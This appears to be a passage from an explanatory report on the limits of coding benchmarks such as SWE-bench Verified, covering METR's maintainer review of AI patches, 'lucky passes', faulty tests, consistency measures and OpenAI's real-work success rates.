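METR (2026) had four maintainers do this review for patches from SWE-bench Verified. Two were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI.

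The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged long before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches.

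The 68% has a standard error of 6.8 points, which METR's margins of error don't include. This uncertainty could change the adjusted gap by several points, but it couldn't explain all of it.

Some rejected patches broke other code or didn't fix the issue. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. METR does not conclude that agents can't produce mergeable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. All five models are now more than a year old. METR also used attempts from before February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and scores improved significantly.

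METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found one where they would have accepted such a patch. OpenAI, by contrast, judged that most of the tasks its o3 model didn't solve consistently were faulty. Both findings can be right, since a patch may fix the bug, fail an unfair test and still fall short of a maintainer's standards.

### Whether merge rates rise with test scores

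A gain in test score doesn't necessarily bring a similar gain in mergeable work. The table shows how many patches from each model passed the tests, and METR's estimate of the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate under each standard:

| Model | Passing patches (95 tasks) | Time horizon, tests | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
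| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, nine more patches passed the tests, but the share that maintainers would merge barely rose. The change was mostly from patches that failed the tests to patches that passed but had poor code quality. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, only three more patches passed, and the main improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 passed one more task than Opus 4, but METR found its code quality substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

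The time horizons are rough because most Verified tasks are similar in length. METR trusts the large difference between the two columns but not the exact values.

METR also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (standard error 5.5). It fell to 4.1 points when METR left out GPT-5, the only one of the five models that had not been state-of-the-art at its release. Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores for Sphinx and pytest, but not for scikit-learn. The study is therefore strong evidence that test scores overstate mergeable work, but only weak evidence that the gap is widening.

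### Passes reached by luck

Two passing patches can also come from very different ways of working. *AgentLens*, by researchers from Microsoft and the University of Illinois, analysed the steps that agents took on 47 Verified tasks. The dataset included 1,815 attempts by eight models in the OpenHands scaffold, of which 1,136 passed.

Their program labels each step as exploring, implementing, checking or organising. It then merges several passing attempts at the same task into a map of routes that worked, and scores another attempt on how well its steps match the map and whether they follow a sensible order. It classed 20.2% of the passes as ideal, 69.1% as solid and 10.7% as *lucky passes*. The 122 lucky passes fall into five types:

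| Type | Share of lucky passes |
|---|---|
| Repeated trial and error | 34.4% |
| Incomplete fix that the tests accept | 33.6% |
| Short attempt with no checking | 15.6% |
| Unusual but valid approach | 12.3% |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 4.1% |

The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 45.9% of its attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 42.9%, but without the lucky passes, Gemini leads 39.6% to 38.9%. All eight models ranked differently on the average quality of their passes than on pass rate.

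"Lucky" is a misleading name for some of these attempts. A valid approach is no worse for being unusual, and a short attempt may have been right the first time. Only the incomplete fixes are clearly wrong. The cut-off for a lucky pass is also somewhat arbitrary. The researchers chose the value that best separated passes from failures on a related score in a pilot. That score separates them only moderately well, since a randomly chosen pass scores higher than a randomly chosen failure about 77% of the time.

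Trial and error may be harmless when tests are quick and mistakes are easy to undo, but it is riskier when tests are expensive or an action cannot be undone, such as deleting customer data.

### What benchmarks leave out of the job

Coding benchmarks give an agent one well-described problem and grade its final answer. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that this no longer matches how people use agents. In their open-source system, one agent splits a requested feature into smaller issues, others write the code, and still others review and test it. The result depends on the whole system, and a benchmark score doesn't show which part failed.

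Gorinova and colleagues also object to tests that come from a single human fix, because such tests reject other valid designs and don't measure whether the new code duplicates old code or fits the project's style. They recommend tests that accept several valid designs, separate measurements of each part of the system, and full details of the set-up with every score. FrontierCode addresses part of this criticism by grading code against merge standards.

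The researchers work at Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, so they have an interest in shifting attention from models to the rest of the system. They accept that a test of the whole system reflects real use and want the other measurements alongside it. They also acknowledge that specifying what good software should do without prescribing how to write it is an unsolved problem.

Review can shrink a small lead. Suppose one agent solves 80% of tasks on its first attempt and another solves 82%. If reviewers catch three-quarters of each agent's failures and the agents repair those, the final rates are 95% and 95.5%. The lead falls from 2 points to half a point, although reviewers still spend more time on the weaker agent's work.

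### Why one point can matter near the top

The best argument for taking small gains seriously is that people notice failures more than successes. Moving from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, while moving from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. The effect is larger still when a job needs many tasks to succeed in a row. The last column assumes that failures are independent:

| Change in score | Failures per 100 tasks | Reduction in failures | Chance that 20 tasks in a row succeed |
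|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 50 to 49 | 2% | close to 0 for both |
| 80% to 81% | 20 to 19 | 5% | 1.2% to 1.5% |
| 95% to 96% | 5 to 4 | 20% | 36% to 44% |
| 98% to 99% | 2 to 1 | 50% | 67% to 82% |

A developer who delegates 100 tasks a week would deal with one failure instead of two. If each failure takes an hour to find and repair, the extra point saves an hour a week.

Chance also has less effect on scores near the top. The formula for independent scores gives about 29,000 tasks per system to detect a 1-point gap with 80% power at a score of 75%, but only about 2,300 for a gap between 98% and 99%, which is still far more than most coding benchmarks have. On 500 tasks, a system scoring 98% would fail ten and a system scoring 99% would fail five. That five-task lead is one task short of the smallest that can be significant in the paired test.

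Repeated runs can settle the narrower question of which system does better on those 500 tasks. With five runs of each system, a 1-point gap at this level would be at least 2.9 standard errors.

### When counting failures misleads

The argument depends on the remaining failures being real errors. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's tasks have tests that reject correct work. A flawless programmer whose work those tests reject would score 95%. A system can reach 98% only by passing at least three of every five faulty tasks, perhaps by remembering the original fix. A rival at 99% may have passed four of every five faulty tasks and made the same number of real errors.

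Faulty tasks can also hide progress. If 5 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are faulty and two systems fail all 5, scores of 93% and 94% mean 7 and 6 failures, a reduction of 14%. But failures on the valid tasks fall from 2 to 1, a reduction of 50%.

SWE-bench Verified has too many faulty tasks for a small gain in score to show better software work. Claude Fable 5's score of 95% leaves 25 failures, fewer than the 82 tasks OpenAI judged faulty. Claude Mythos 5 scored half a point higher, which is 10% fewer failures, but nobody can tell from the scores whether any of those failures were on fair tasks.

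Tests can also accept wrong solutions. If they do so on ten of every hundred tasks, a system whose score rises from 98% to 99% reduces its actual failures from 12 to 11 per hundred, or by about 8%. If failures are judged by maintainers' standards, METR's results suggest that there could be far more hidden ones.

One remedy is to clean the benchmark and then require a perfect score. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes revised versions of existing benchmarks, including six in mathematics that range from single operations to high-school problems. The hardest set a model completes without mistakes marks the limit of its reliability. The revised sets have 100 to 274 questions, and a model that fails about 1% of the time could still get a perfect score on even the largest.

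### Consistency on easy questions

Two systems with the same score near 100% can also differ in how consistent they are. Suppose both score 97%. System A has a 3% chance of failing each time it attempts any task, while system B always fails the same 3% of tasks and always passes the rest. On a randomly chosen task, A has an 88.5% chance of succeeding four times in a row, and B has a 97% chance. If A fails a task, a second attempt will usually succeed, but retrying never helps B. Users can learn which tasks not to give B, but they have to check everything A does.

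In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of consistency on questions most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. They tested 18 models on 544 questions, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related versions, they scored 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%.

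The spread among the five therefore grew from 2 points to 12. All five reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could answer the questions, but not reliably. With 136 groups of questions, a consistency score of 86% has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the full 12-point spread, though it could explain smaller gaps.

This supports looking closely at near-full scores, but not trusting small leads in them, because the single-try scores did not show the large differences. A benchmark has to report repeated success directly, as Ehrenberg's leaderboard for senior-level engineering tasks now does.

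The exact figures don't apply to coding. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five trial models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so failures are more common than on ordinary easy questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers also left out agents so that the results would reflect the model and not its scaffold.

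### Measures taken from real work

Companies can avoid some problems of benchmarks by measuring how often agents succeed at work that people actually give them. These tasks have no published solutions, and someone needed the result. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help:

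| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These increases are much larger than a typical lead on a benchmark, but the tasks were not the same in both months. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and on 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Suppose a team gave its agents only these two kinds of work. If the share of monitoring rose from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents had not improved. This rise is almost as large as the reported increase for two-to-four-hour tasks.

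The shift could also make the success rate understate the improvement, because researchers may delegate harder work as they come to trust agents. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that agents were doing more monitoring and taking on longer, more complex tasks.

OpenAI also evaluates its own products. In the September analysis, an AI agent decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 47 clearly failed and 13 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 46%, while the true rate could be between 40% and 53%. OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison. Outsiders can't check either set of results because the tasks are private. OpenAI acknowledges that success rates are difficult to measure and validate, and it published the weak result for serving code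 along with the strong ones.

Success rates also depend on how a report counts human help. The page description of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a 75% failure rate for serving code, based on a 25% success rate. But the 25% counts only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, so the other 75% may include tasks they finished with help. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

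Gorinova and colleagues cite a collection of 456,000 pull requests by coding agents in 61,000 public repositories, where anyone can check the data. Projects accepted between 35% and 64% of the pull requests, compared with scores above 70% on Verified. The comparison is loose because the pull requests and the benchmark involve different tasks, and a project can decline a sound change, for example because it no longer wants the feature. Acceptance rates also can't rank two agents fairly if people give them different kinds of work.

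Experiments can remove that bias by assigning the tools at random. Michels and colleagues compare field experiments in which developers with AI tools completed 26% more tasks per week with a randomised trial by METR in which developers with AI tools took 19% longer. In another source, team records showed that time spent reviewing code rose by 441%. Michels and colleagues suspect that AI helps with new code but helps less on mature projects, or even slows people down, but none of the studies they reviewed was designed to test this.

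METR's trial took place in early 2025, when the best models could solve 40–52% of the Verified tasks, so it is weak evidence about current agents. The trial and the field experiments also measured different things. But both compared working with AI to working without it, a far larger difference than that between two models whose scores are one point apart, and they still found opposite effects.
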